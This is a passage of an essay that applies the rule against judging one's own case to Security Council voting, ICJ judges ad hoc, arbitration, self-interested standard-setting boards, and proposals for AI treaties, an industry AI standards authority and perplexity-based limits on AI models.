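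Members took the duty seriously for a few years. *In Hindsight* (2014), by Security Council Report, a non-profit that follows the Council, lists six states that complied. France and Britain abstained in 1946 on the withdrawal of their troops from Lebanon and Syria, though they refused to concede that there was a dispute. Britain abstained eleven times in 1947 on proposals about its dispute with Egypt. India and Pakistan each took no part in votes on their conflict while they sat on the Council. In 1960 Argentina did not take part in the vote on Israel's capture of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann on Argentine territory, and no state has clearly complied since.

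The breaches are better known. Chappell and Svoboda (2022), in *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?*, describe the Soviet Union's 1983 veto of an investigation into the shooting down of a Korean airliner in Soviet airspace. In 2014 Russia vetoed a resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea. Sievers and Daws (2017), in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, point out that the draft fell under Chapter VI because it urged the parties to resolve "this dispute" peacefully. Yet no Council member objected to Russia's vote. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) suggests that the other permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own votes in later disputes.

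A state that doesn't want to abstain can call the matter a "situation" instead of a "dispute", or argue that the Council is acting under Chapter VII. During the Falklands War, Panama asked whether the parties had to abstain, and Britain voted after persuading the Council's president that the resolution fell under Chapter VII. In 1992 Libya objected to Britain, France and the United States voting on the bombing of civilian airliners. The president that month was the British representative, who made no formal ruling and later said that the Council had not been dealing with a dispute. If members ask for a vote on whether a state must abstain, that state may be able to veto the decision too.

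The duty has been neglected so much that some lawyers have wondered whether it has lapsed. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, argues that it remains valid law and that the text of a draft resolution could show who the parties are. The evidence favours him on validity, because governments have kept protesting at breaches and the UN's members called for full compliance with Article 27(3) in their 2024 Pact for the Future. Enforcement looks less likely. At a debate in November 2025, nine speakers from outside the Council, some of them speaking for groups of states, asked for the duty to be observed, but no Council member did.

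Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a state that suspects a breach may complain to the Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in October 2022, alleging that the United States and Ukraine were developing biological weapons together. It proposed that a commission of all fifteen Council members investigate, which would have made both Russia and the United States investigators. Both also voted on the proposal. Only two members supported it, and several said Russia had offered no credible evidence, so it would have failed even if Russia and the United States had abstained. But a well-founded complaint against a permanent member would go to the same Council. If an AI treaty copied this procedure, the two leading powers could each veto any inquiry into their own laboratories. They would have a duty to abstain, but they could probably evade it.

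### Consent, vetoes and self-judging clauses

The veto was deliberate. When smaller states objected to it at the San Francisco conference in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy of the draft. The great powers said they could not be expected to act on serious questions of peace because of a decision they had not agreed to. They would have to ratify any amendment removing the veto.

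International courts can hear a case between states only if both consent. In 1923 the Permanent Court declined to advise on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia because Russia had not agreed to any such procedure. A state that has never accepted a court's authority can therefore keep judging its own conduct without breaking any rule of procedure. Consent does not guarantee compliance either. The United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice, lost in 1986, and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. The UN Charter's duty on parties to a dispute to abstain from voting does not extend to its provision on enforcing the Court's judgments.

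States can also consent to a court's jurisdiction but reserve the power to decide what that consent covers. When the United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946, Senator Connally had the Senate exclude domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". France made a similar reservation. When France sued Norway over unpaid loans, Norway was entitled to rely on France's reservation as if it were its own, declared the matter domestic, and won in 1957. Lauterpacht, by then a judge on the Court, thought France's whole acceptance was invalid because a state does not take on a legal obligation if it alone decides whether it is bound.

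A self-judging clause has the same effect inside a treaty. It is an exception that a state claims the right to apply by its own judgment alone, usually for national security. Its reach depends on its wording and on whether any court can hear the case, as a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel showed in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019).

Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail to Central Asia. Russia relied on a security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The exception lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its decision. The United States, which was not a party to the case, also argued that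 each state could judge for itself whether the exception applied.

The panel disagreed with both. It held that the panel had to decide, as questions of fact, whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it. Ordinary political or economic differences would not count as an emergency. The words "it considers" allowed Russia to define its security interests and decide what was necessary to protect them, but it had to do so in good faith. Russia had to describe those interests clearly enough to show that they were genuine, and its measures had to be not implausible as a way of protecting them. A state would have to explain its interests in more detail the further the crisis was from armed conflict. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency, and it ruled in Russia's favor.

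In 2022 other WTO panels used similar reasoning to reject American claims that tariffs on steel and aluminium were security measures. The United States refused to accept that anyone could review its security decisions. It appealed to an appellate body that had no members left to hear the case, so the rulings had no effect.

### A security exception in an AI treaty

Suppose an AI treaty required each state to admit inspectors to laboratories that train frontier models, with an exception worded like the one Russia used, and a leading power invoked its security to turn the inspectors away. A tribunal that followed the WTO panel would ask whether there was a real emergency, and rivalry over who builds the best models would not qualify by itself. If there was an emergency, the government would have to name the security interest at stake and show that its refusal was plausibly connected to that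 interest. Refusing to let foreign inspectors copy a military AI model would pass easily. Refusing to reveal whether a consumer chatbot had failed a test for help with biological weapons would be harder to justify, though a government could argue that the result would guide terrorists.

Governments would probably want a broader exception than that. GATT also lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to its essential security interests", even without a war or emergency. This matters little in a trade treaty because tariffs are usually public. But an AI treaty would depend on information about training runs and test results, so the same clause could let states withhold most of what inspectors need. A tribunal might still require good faith, but it would have few facts to test it against.

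Parts of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) go further than letting states judge their own exceptions. States need not apply its rules to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope altogether. When a subject is outside a treaty's scope, a state has no obligation under that treaty, so it doesn't need to claim the right to judge whether an exception applies.

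### Which bodies does the rule bind?

The rule binds international courts and tribunals, through their statutes and as a general principle. It binds an agency such as the IMO when the agency has accepted a tribunal that requires neutral first decisions. It binds Security Council members in votes on the peaceful settlement of their own disputes, although they rarely obey it. After Mosul, there is also a good argument that it binds a political body with power to settle a particular dispute, if the treaty leaves the question open. It doesn't give anyone a general right to have a court review what a state has decided about itself.

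The rule in international law does not cover voluntary AI commitments. A developer that announces its model is below the threshold in its own safety policy isn't exercising judicial power over another party, and it has usually made no treaty promise to anyone. A government that endorses the announcement does not thereby agree to let another state challenge it. National law may impose duties on the company, and a misleading statement may cause it trouble with customers or investors. But a country that fears the model has no international tribunal where it can argue that the developer was judge in its own case.

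The position would change if states turned such commitments into a treaty and gave some body the power to rule on complaints. The developer's home state would then have to persuade the other states to include its right to vote in the treaty, or face the argument that succeeded against Turkey in 1925, that a party's vote does not count in its own case.

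## How do international courts handle judges with a side?

Under the Mosul opinion, a government's delegate on a political council had no vote on that government's own dispute. But a judge at the International Court of Justice may hear a case involving the judge's own country, and a country with no judge on the Court may choose one for its case. Most national courts would treat either arrangement as a breach of the rule against judging one's own case. The Court and its predecessor have worked this way for a century, so their record is good evidence of what happens when judges with opposing loyalties sit together.

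### Who may sit

The International Court of Justice has fifteen judges, no two from the same country. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect them to nine-year terms and may re-elect them. The Statute, the Court's founding treaty, describes them as independent judges "elected regardless of their nationality", and each judge declares in open court that he or she will be impartial.

Suppose Canada sues Chile, and the bench includes a Canadian but no Chilean. Under Article 31 of the Statute, the Canadian keeps the right to sit. Chile may then choose a judge ad hoc, who serves for that case alone and votes on equal terms with the others. If neither country had a national on the bench, each could choose a judge. Two countries suing Chile in the same interest would count as one party and get one judge between them. A country need not choose one of its own nationals as judge ad hoc,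 and governments often pick an eminent foreigner.

Earlier work on a case can disqualify a judge, though nationality cannot. Article 17 bars people from deciding a case in which they have already taken part, whether as a party's lawyer, as a member of another court or "in any other capacity". Article 24 covers other grounds for recusal. A judge who sees a "special reason" not to sit tells the president, and the president can also raise the matter with a judge. If the two disagree, the Court decides. The same provisions apply to judges ad hoc. A professor who had advised Chile on the dispute could not sit, but one who had lived in Santiago all her life and hoped Chile would win probably could.

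### Why the drafters added judges instead of removing them

Ten jurists drafted the original provision at The Hague in the summer of 1920. Kirchmair (2022), in *Moving the International Court of Justice from Bilateralism*, follows their debate speaker by speaker. Albert de Lapradelle of France wanted judges to withdraw when their own country was a party and be replaced by an assessor, who could advise the Court but not vote. He expected a national judge always to record his disapproval of a judgment against his country. Bernard Loder of the Netherlands, who became the Court's first president, objected that judges chosen by the parties belonged in arbitration. Such judges did originate there, and De Brabandere (2021), in *The Role of the Judge ad hoc in Interstate Litigation*, traces them to the arbitrations of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

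Most of the committee disagreed with them. Lord Phillimore of Britain wanted each party to have a judge who would protect its interests and explain its legal system to the other judges. Mineichirō Adachi of Japan thought such a judge could also explain the judgment to people at home. Elihu Root, a former American secretary of state, said that a mere assessor would satisfy neither the great powers nor the small ones. The committee held its last discussion of the matter in private and left no record of it.

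Its report declared that there was no danger of judges favouring their own countries, which is hard to reconcile with a provision for offsetting such judges. In 1927 a committee of the Court's own judges wrote more candidly that no influence on men was "more powerful, more pervasive, or more subtle" than allegiance to their homeland, and that the Statute dealt openly with that fact.

Donoghue (2022), in *Speech of Judge Joan E. Donoghue*, argues that if the only purpose was to cancel a partial vote, removing the judge would have been simpler. Donoghue, then the Court's president, also argued that one guaranteed vote out of sixteen or seventeen is worth very little to a government. On her account, the drafters cared more about confidence, because governments would be more willing to use the Court if they knew that somebody in its private deliberations understood them. Elihu Lauterpacht, whom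 Bosnia chose as its judge ad hoc in its genocide case against Yugoslavia, thought he had to remain impartial but also had a special duty to see that, within reason, his colleagues fully appreciated every relevant argument for Bosnia.

Other lawyers have doubted that the Court needs such help. Elihu's father, Hersch Lauterpacht, said the Court could learn whatever it needed from the written and oral proceedings. Thomas Buergenthal, an American who sat on the Court from 2000 to 2010, said a party's lawyers are responsible for making sure the judges understand its arguments.

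They are probably right about information, but the drafters' case depends mainly on whether governments accept judgments. A government that loses at the Court can often ignore the judgment, so its willingness to accept defeat matters more than a driver's does in traffic court. *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2004) cites a count by Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams in which states complied 86 percent of the time when both sides had agreed to bring that particular dispute, and 40 percent when the Court relied on a general acceptance of its authority given in advance. The count doesn't measure the effect of judges ad hoc, but it suggests that governments obey more readily when they have recently agreed to be judged.

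In 2009 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a judge from the accused state must not hear an individual's complaint against that state. Balancing the bench with a judge from each side would have been awkward, since the individual has no judge to appoint.

Kirchmair thinks judges at The Hague could achieve the same result themselves by standing aside under Article 24 whenever their own country is a party. He argues that this would also rule out judges ad hoc. The Statute seems to contradict this, because it lets each party choose a judge when neither has one on the bench. When the French judge Ronny Abraham stood aside from a case that Djibouti had brought against France, France appointed Gilbert Guillaume, a former president of the Court. Excluding both national judges and judges ad hoc would probably require amending the Statute.

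### Judge Elaraby and the wall

In December 2003 the UN General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. Israel objected to one of the judges, Nabil Elaraby of Egypt. He had been chief legal adviser to the Egyptian foreign ministry, had advised Egypt's delegation at the Camp David peace talks in 1978, and had represented Egypt in the same General Assembly session that later requested the opinion. In August 2001, two months before his election to the Court, he had given a newspaper interview about Israel.

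In *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall* (2004), the judges of the International Court of Justice rejected the objection to Elaraby and let him sit, by thirteen votes to one, with Elaraby not voting. They relied on a 1971 case about Namibia, in which South Africa had objected to three judges for what they had done at the UN as their governments' representatives. Elaraby too had acted as a diplomat, mostly many years earlier, and the wall came before the General Assembly session only after he had stopped taking part in it. He had given no opinion on the wall in the interview. The judges therefore found that he had not "previously taken part" in the case.

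The American judge cast the only vote against. Buergenthal (2004), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Buergenthal*, accepted that Elaraby's diplomatic work did not disqualify him, because a diplomat states his government's views. But in the interview Elaraby had spoken for himself, saying that the occupation was against international law and that Israel was trying to confuse matters by calling the territories "disputed". Buergenthal thought that Article 17 listed only the worst conflicts of interest, and that every court must also ask whether a judge appears to have made up his mind. He stressed that he did not doubt the integrity of Elaraby, a good friend.

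On the interview, Buergenthal has the better argument. The Court could not assess the wall without deciding the status of the land under it, and Elaraby had already told a newspaper his view of that status. The majority could reply that many international judges come from foreign ministries, so a strict test of appearances might leave no judges to hear a case about a famous conflict. That is a good reason to overlook a diplomatic career but a weaker reason to overlook an interview, which is voluntary. The usual counterweight was also missing, because an advisory case has no formal parties and Israel had no judge on the bench.

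In July 2004 the Court found the wall unlawful by fourteen votes to one. Elaraby's vote did not change the result, and Israel would very likely have rejected the opinion anyway, but the order had given it a respectable reason to do so.

### Choosing and challenging arbitrators

Parties who want more control over who decides their case can go to arbitration. The tribunal usually has three arbitrators. Each side appoints one, and either the parties together or an outside body chooses the third, who chairs the tribunal.

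The ICSID Convention of 1965 set up a centre at the World Bank for disputes between foreign investors and the countries where they invest. Its tribunals normally follow this pattern, but neither side may appoint a citizen of the host country or the investor's country unless the other side agrees. ICSID is therefore stricter about nationality than the Court at The Hague.

A party can challenge an arbitrator for a "manifest" lack of the qualities the Convention requires, including the ability to exercise independent judgment. The other two arbitrators decide the challenge. If they disagree, or if the party has challenged a majority of the tribunal, the president of the World Bank decides. In *Blue Bank v. Venezuela* (2013), the president, Jim Yong Kim, removed an arbitrator whose law firm was acting against Venezuela in a similar case. He held that an obvious appearance of bias was enough,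 without proof of actual bias. This is close to the test Buergenthal had urged on his colleagues.

The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* sort common situations by colour. An arbitrator with a significant financial stake in the outcome falls on a red list and can't serve even if both parties consent, under the guidelines' principle that nobody can be their own judge. The parties can waive some lesser conflicts on the red list if they know about them. Arbitrators should disclose orange situations, such as repeated appointments by the same party, but needn't disclose green ones. The general test is whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would have justifiable doubts about the arbitrator. The guidelines are binding only if the parties adopt them, though tribunals often consult them.

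Tribunals that arbitrate between states have been more lenient. When Mauritius brought a case against Britain over the Chagos Islands, it challenged Britain's appointee, Christopher Greenwood, who had often advised the British government and recently helped it choose a new chief legal adviser. In 2011 the other four arbitrators rejected the challenge and declined to apply standards written mainly for commercial cases. Mao's *Impartiality in International Adjudication* (2019) treats arbitration between states as a better model for the Court at The Hague than any one country's public law. Following that model would support lenience towards judges with national ties.

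Who decides a challenge matters a good deal. The Court's judges ruled on Elaraby, whom they had to keep working with, and ICSID arbitrators who rule on a colleague know they may be challenged next. The arbitration rules of the UN Commission on International Trade Law send a contested challenge to an outside appointing authority. This is closer to the spirit of the rule against judging one's own case, because the person deciding has no seat on the tribunal to protect.

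### Do judges vote for their own side?

Posner and de Figueiredo examined the Court's votes from 1946 to 2004. They recorded whether each judge favoured the country bringing the case or the country defending it. A judge who dissented because the majority had given the claimant too little counted as favouring the claimant. They then compared judges who had a tie to one party with judges who had none. If nationality made no difference, a French judge would back France about as often as the rest of the bench did.

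Judges with no tie to either party backed a given party about 50 percent of the time, while judges from a party's own country, or appointed by it, backed it 85 to 90 percent of the time. Ma and Guo (2017) repeated the analysis in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* for the eighteen cases from 2005 to 2016 in which the Court voted on substantive questions, and got nearly the same result. The earlier figures below are the published ones, which Kirchmair reproduces.

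| Votes for the judge's own side | Elected judges | Judges ad hoc | Judges with no tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner and de Figueiredo, 1946–2004 | 49 of 56 (88%) | 94 of 104 (90%) | about 50% |
| Ma and Guo, 2005–2016 | 2 of 2 | 29 of 33 (88%) | about 50% |

The first study finds hardly any difference in independence between elected judges and judges ad hoc, whom a government picks for a single case, even though elected judges have nine-year terms and a reputation to protect. Adam Smith, in a rival study published in 2005, put elected judges at 70 percent and judges ad hoc at 89 percent, and thought critics had exaggerated the problem. He mixed procedural votes in with the final ones, and Kirchmair finds his methods less convincing. Ma and Guo can't settle the question, because only two of their thirty-five judges with a tie were elected.

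In the later study, only four judges ad hoc, including Guillaume, voted against the country that had appointed them, and each time the entire bench agreed on the main claim. Whenever at least one other judge supported the appointing country's position, the judge ad hoc did too.

None of this proves that the judges voted wrongly, since nobody has an independent list of the right answers. Smith's suggestion that a judge who sides with his own country may simply have reasoned his way there could explain any one vote, but not why judges without a tie, who heard the same arguments, divided about evenly. Governments may well choose judges who already share their view of the law, and those judges can be sincere when they side with them. Clear cases also tend to settle before judgment, which leaves the Court with hard ones, where loyalty can more easily affect a vote. Under the rule, the cause of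 the pattern matters less than the pattern itself. Tumey did not have to show why the mayor had convicted him, and a country facing a judge who sides with its opponent nine times in ten has a similar complaint.

On a large bench, two opposite votes cancel out and the other judges decide. The arrangement therefore depends on how neutral those judges are, and the evidence on that is less consistent. Posner and de Figueiredo found that these judges leaned towards countries similar to their own in wealth and political system. Ma and Guo found no such effect after accounting for nationality, though with eighteen cases they could easily have missed a moderate one. In *Decision Making on the World Court*, Dyevre (2025) estimated each judge's position from all the non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 and compared it with the position of the judge's country in General Assembly votes. The two matched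 fairly well, and the main division on the Court, as in the Assembly, was between more and less pro-Western members. Because the study leaves out unanimous votes, it shows how judges divide when they disagree, but not how often politics changes a result. It also can't separate loyalty to a government from a legal outlook that judges picked up at home.

In 2016, for example, the Court dismissed the Marshall Islands' claim that Britain had failed in its duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. The judges split eight to eight on whether there was a legal dispute to decide, and the president, a Frenchman, broke the tie in Britain's favour. Kirchmair notes that six of the eight judges on Britain's side came from countries with nuclear weapons. No judge from such a country voted the other way. Only one of the six was British, so the other five counted as neutral under Article 31.

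### A panel of three for AI

In a hypothetical case, China accuses an American company of releasing a model that gives more help with biological weapons than a treaty allows. A panel of one Chinese member, one American member and a neutral chair will rule on it. This example assumes that each national member votes for their own country's side with probability 0.875, the middle of the range that Posner and de Figueiredo report, and that the two vote independently.

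The two national members split when both back their own side (probability 0.875 × 0.875, or about 0.766) or both vote against it (0.125 × 0.125, or about 0.016). This happens in about 78 percent of cases, and the chair then decides. In the other 22 percent they agree, and the chair's vote makes no difference. If each backed their own side 95 percent of the time, they would split in about 90 percent of cases.

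The result is close to what happened at The Hague. In seventeen of the eighteen cases Ma and Guo studied, both parties had a judge, and those two judges split in thirteen of the seventeen (76 percent).

So a panel like this usually works as one neutral judge and two well-informed advocates who can also vote. That could be a decent arrangement for AI. The American member could explain why a low test score was reliable, and the Chinese member could point out where the testers had stopped too early. If the American member voted against the American company, Washington would find the ruling much harder to dismiss. But the two powers would have strong reasons to fight over the chair, and either could block the panel by refusing to agree on one. A chair whose country bought its computer chips from one power, or owed the other a lot of money, would not be neutral in practice.

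The calculation leaves out a lot. Votes are not independent, since both members see the same evidence. When a model has plainly failed its test, even the member from its own side may concede, as the four judges ad hoc did. The chair's vote will therefore matter most in doubtful cases. Panel members also talk to each other, and a determined one may persuade the chair. The figure of 0.875 comes from lawyers on a bench of about sixteen, where a single vote seldom changes the result. On a panel of three it often would, so governments would presumably press their members harder. Dissents in three-member investment tribunals suggest as much. Albert Jan van den Berg found in 2011 that nearly all of the 34 he examined came from the arbitrator the losing side had appointed.

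The most dangerous assumption is that the two members want opposite things. That is reasonable when one power accuses the other's company, but much less so when a country with no frontier developer complains that both powers' thresholds are too lax, or that neither lets outsiders run evaluations. The American and Chinese members could then outvote the chair two to one, much as the judges from nuclear-armed countries sided with Britain. Giving the complaining country its own member would produce a tie at best.

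## Does the rule apply to those who write the standards?

A panel deciding whether an American model breaks a treaty has to apply a threshold that somebody wrote earlier. If the companies that build the models wrote that threshold, even an honest panel might clear all their models. So it matters whether writing a standard counts as judging.

On the narrow view, the rule doesn't apply to those who write the standards. Judges decide what one party owes another, and a stake in the result is a good reason to remove them. Lawmakers always have a stake because they write rules for everybody, themselves included. They drive under the speed limits they set. Vermeule points out that in many places they also set their own salaries and draw the boundaries of the districts that elect them. If an interest disqualified them, nobody could legislate, which was Jeutner's objection to applying the rule to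 politics.

James Madison extended the rule to legislators in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), one of the essays that argued for ratifying the U.S. Constitution. He argued that many important laws are in effect "judicial determinations" about the rights of large groups of citizens. When a legislature votes on a law about private debts, creditors and debtors are the opposing parties, and whichever side has more votes wins. Vermeule replies that this stretches the maxim in at least two ways, because legislators are not judges and their interest in a law is usually indirect.

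Madison thought that in lawmaking the interested parties had to be the judges, and he hoped that a large republic would contain too many factions for any one to win a majority easily. That safeguard works less well for AI, because a handful of companies might write the standards and all of them could gain from lax ones.

### Optometrists and dentists

American courts have mostly taken the narrow view. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, proposed to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had already criticised such advertising, and advertisers sued to remove him from the proceeding. They relied on a 1970 decision about a career school called Cinderella. That decision barred a commissioner from judging a company if a disinterested observer could conclude that he had already partly made up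 his mind.

The trial judge agreed with the advertisers. According to a Cato Institute commentary, he reasoned that Congress had made the FTC hold hearings almost as formal as a trial, so its rule-making was "neither wholly legislative nor wholly adjudicative". The appeals court reversed him in *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979). Judge Tamm held that the Cinderella test did not apply to rule-making, and that a commissioner had to stand aside only if there was clear and convincing proof of "an unalterably closed mind".

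Pertschuk had an opinion about the advertisements but no financial stake in them. People who make policy can hardly avoid having opinions about it, which is a good reason for a lax test but a much weaker reason for letting people write rules they will profit from.

The optometry cases are closer to that problem. In Alabama, an association of independent optometrists accused optometrists who worked for Lee Optical of unprofessional conduct. Every member of the state board that would hear the charges belonged to the association. Nearly half of the state's optometrists worked for companies, so revoking their licences would have sent many customers to independent optometrists like the board's members. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the board had too large a financial stake to hear the charges. Justice White, who had dissented a year earlier when the Court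 disqualified the mayor of Monroeville, wrote the opinion.

A similar board in Georgia wrote new rules that would force many optometrists working in shops to change how they practised. Nine of them sued in 1972, arguing that a board of practising optometrists had an economic interest in the rules. The later decision in *Wall v. American Optometric* recounts that a federal court rejected their claim because nothing in the Constitution required that "legislators and rule makers must be free of bias or interest". They could still challenge enforcement, and in 1974 a federal court stopped the same board from hearing disciplinary charges under the rules it had written.

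This line is easy to administer, but it leaves an obvious gap. If a board of independent optometrists is allowed to define working in a shop as misconduct, even an impartial judge in Georgia will have to convict the optometrists who work in shops.

The Supreme Court partly closed the gap through competition law in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. When non-dentists began offering cheaper teeth whitening, dentists complained. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the non-dentists to stop, and they left the market. State law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry, so the board had in effect written that rule itself.

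State agencies are often immune from competition law. The Court held by six votes to three that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has this immunity only if state officials actively supervise it. The supervisors must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not be active in that market themselves. Justice Alito objected in dissent that states have long let doctors and dentists regulate their own professions, and that the majority had not explained how many practitioners it takes to control a board. The ruling lets dentists stay on the board. It does not address due process, so the constitutional rule for people who write standards is still lax.

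### When a general rule names names

The Georgia rules were suspect because everyone could see, before the board adopted them, whom they would hurt. This suggests that writing a general standard becomes more like judging as the standard comes closer to naming who passes. A speed limit names nobody, and any driver can comply by slowing down. But Oklahoma once excused from its literacy test for voters anyone whose ancestors could vote on 1 January 1866, when hardly any Black Americans could. The clause did not mention race, but the date had much the same effect. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1915.

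To apply the test, it helps to ask whether the drafters could have named the winners when they wrote the standard, and whether the losers can do anything to become winners.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does badly on both. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and it bars all other members from acquiring one. The United States and the Soviet Union, which drafted most of the text, put forward identical drafts in August 1967, after that date had passed. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. No other country can qualify through later conduct, so India, which tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. Each nuclear-weapon state that is a member can also preserve this arrangement by vetoing amendments.

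There is a good defence of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states. A definition that covered any country with a bomb would have rewarded each new test with a better legal status, and a future deadline would have started a rush. The other members also consented, and got promises of help with civilian nuclear power and of negotiations on disarmament. So the drafters may well have chosen the safest definition available. But they were deciding their own status, which made everyone else's consent more important than it would be for an ordinary rule. An AI treaty that allowed frontier training only in countries that had already done it would need the same defence, and consent would probably be harder to get.

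### A brokers' regulator for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test the most powerful AI models before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the United States would lead the body, developers would fund it, and it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Hassabis modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for the American brokers who fund it. But a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

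By September, Google was working on the idea of a standards authority with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The three companies had wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that they then planned to launch the authority by early 2027 without federal oversight. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, safety incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. Nobody had specified what enforcement powers it would have.

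So the companies adopted FINRA's funding model without the SEC supervision that comes with it. The Supreme Court's concern about North Carolina's dental board applies fairly directly, because competitors would control the rules of their own market and no outsider could veto them.

Critics of the AI companies' plan for their own standards body have opposite fears. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026), wants binding international rules because he doesn't trust the companies to hold themselves to safety standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accuses the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails and says the dispute is "over who writes them". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the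 body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

Sanders and Gomez could both be right. Suppose the three companies wrote a standard that required exactly the tests they already run, knowing that they already met it. The standard would cost them nothing and make none of their models safer, while a smaller rival might have to spend tens of millions of dollars to comply.

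Standards bodies have seen cruder versions of this. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join an American fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe. The proposal to approve it failed by 394 votes to 390. Many states adopted the association's code as law, so the vote affected many people outside the association. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel companies were not immune from competition law.

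The items on the new body's list raise the problem to different degrees. A duty to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days is close to a speed limit, since any developer can meet it and nobody knows who will have the next incident. Certifying auditors is much closer to judging, because the companies would be choosing who may examine them. A passing score for a dangerous-capability test falls between the two, and is more like judging if those setting it have already run the test on their own models.

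### Perplexity as a yardstick

Companies can also favour themselves, on purpose or not, through what they choose to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The model reads a passage as a series of tokens, each a word or part of one, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Testers take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, reverse the sign, and average the results over the whole text. This average is the log-perplexity, or loss, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a log-perplexity of about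 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to under 0.8 for the newest ones. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity was falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent pace, a developer at 0.80 would reach 0.70 in roughly eight months.

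He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. He did not name a first limit. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

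The measure could favour some companies over others in at least three ways.

A limit on perplexity per token can favor one developer over another because models split text into tokens of different sizes. On the day of the proposal, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117, the one that splits it into 130 tokens scores 117 ÷ 130 = 0.90, and the one that splits it into 180 tokens scores 0.65. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second developer but not the first, although neither model is better. OpenAI staff answered that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* gives a method that amounts to multiplying the second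 score by 180/130, which brings it back to 0.90. But somebody has to insist on the correction, and OpenAI, which proposed the measure, was not the company that needed it.

Another is the choice of text. OpenAI scored its models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Its models may well predict OpenAI's code better than a rival's models would. That would help OpenAI in a contest but hurt it under a limit, where a good score brings a developer closer to having to stop. A company that wanted to rig a limit would pick text that its own models predict badly.

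Third, perplexity covers only pretraining, in which developers train a model to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards the model for solving problems and following instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general index of capability as 127 and 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have the least effect on companies that are good at reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the stages after pretraining.

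Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would push developers to rely more on that stage, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warned that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

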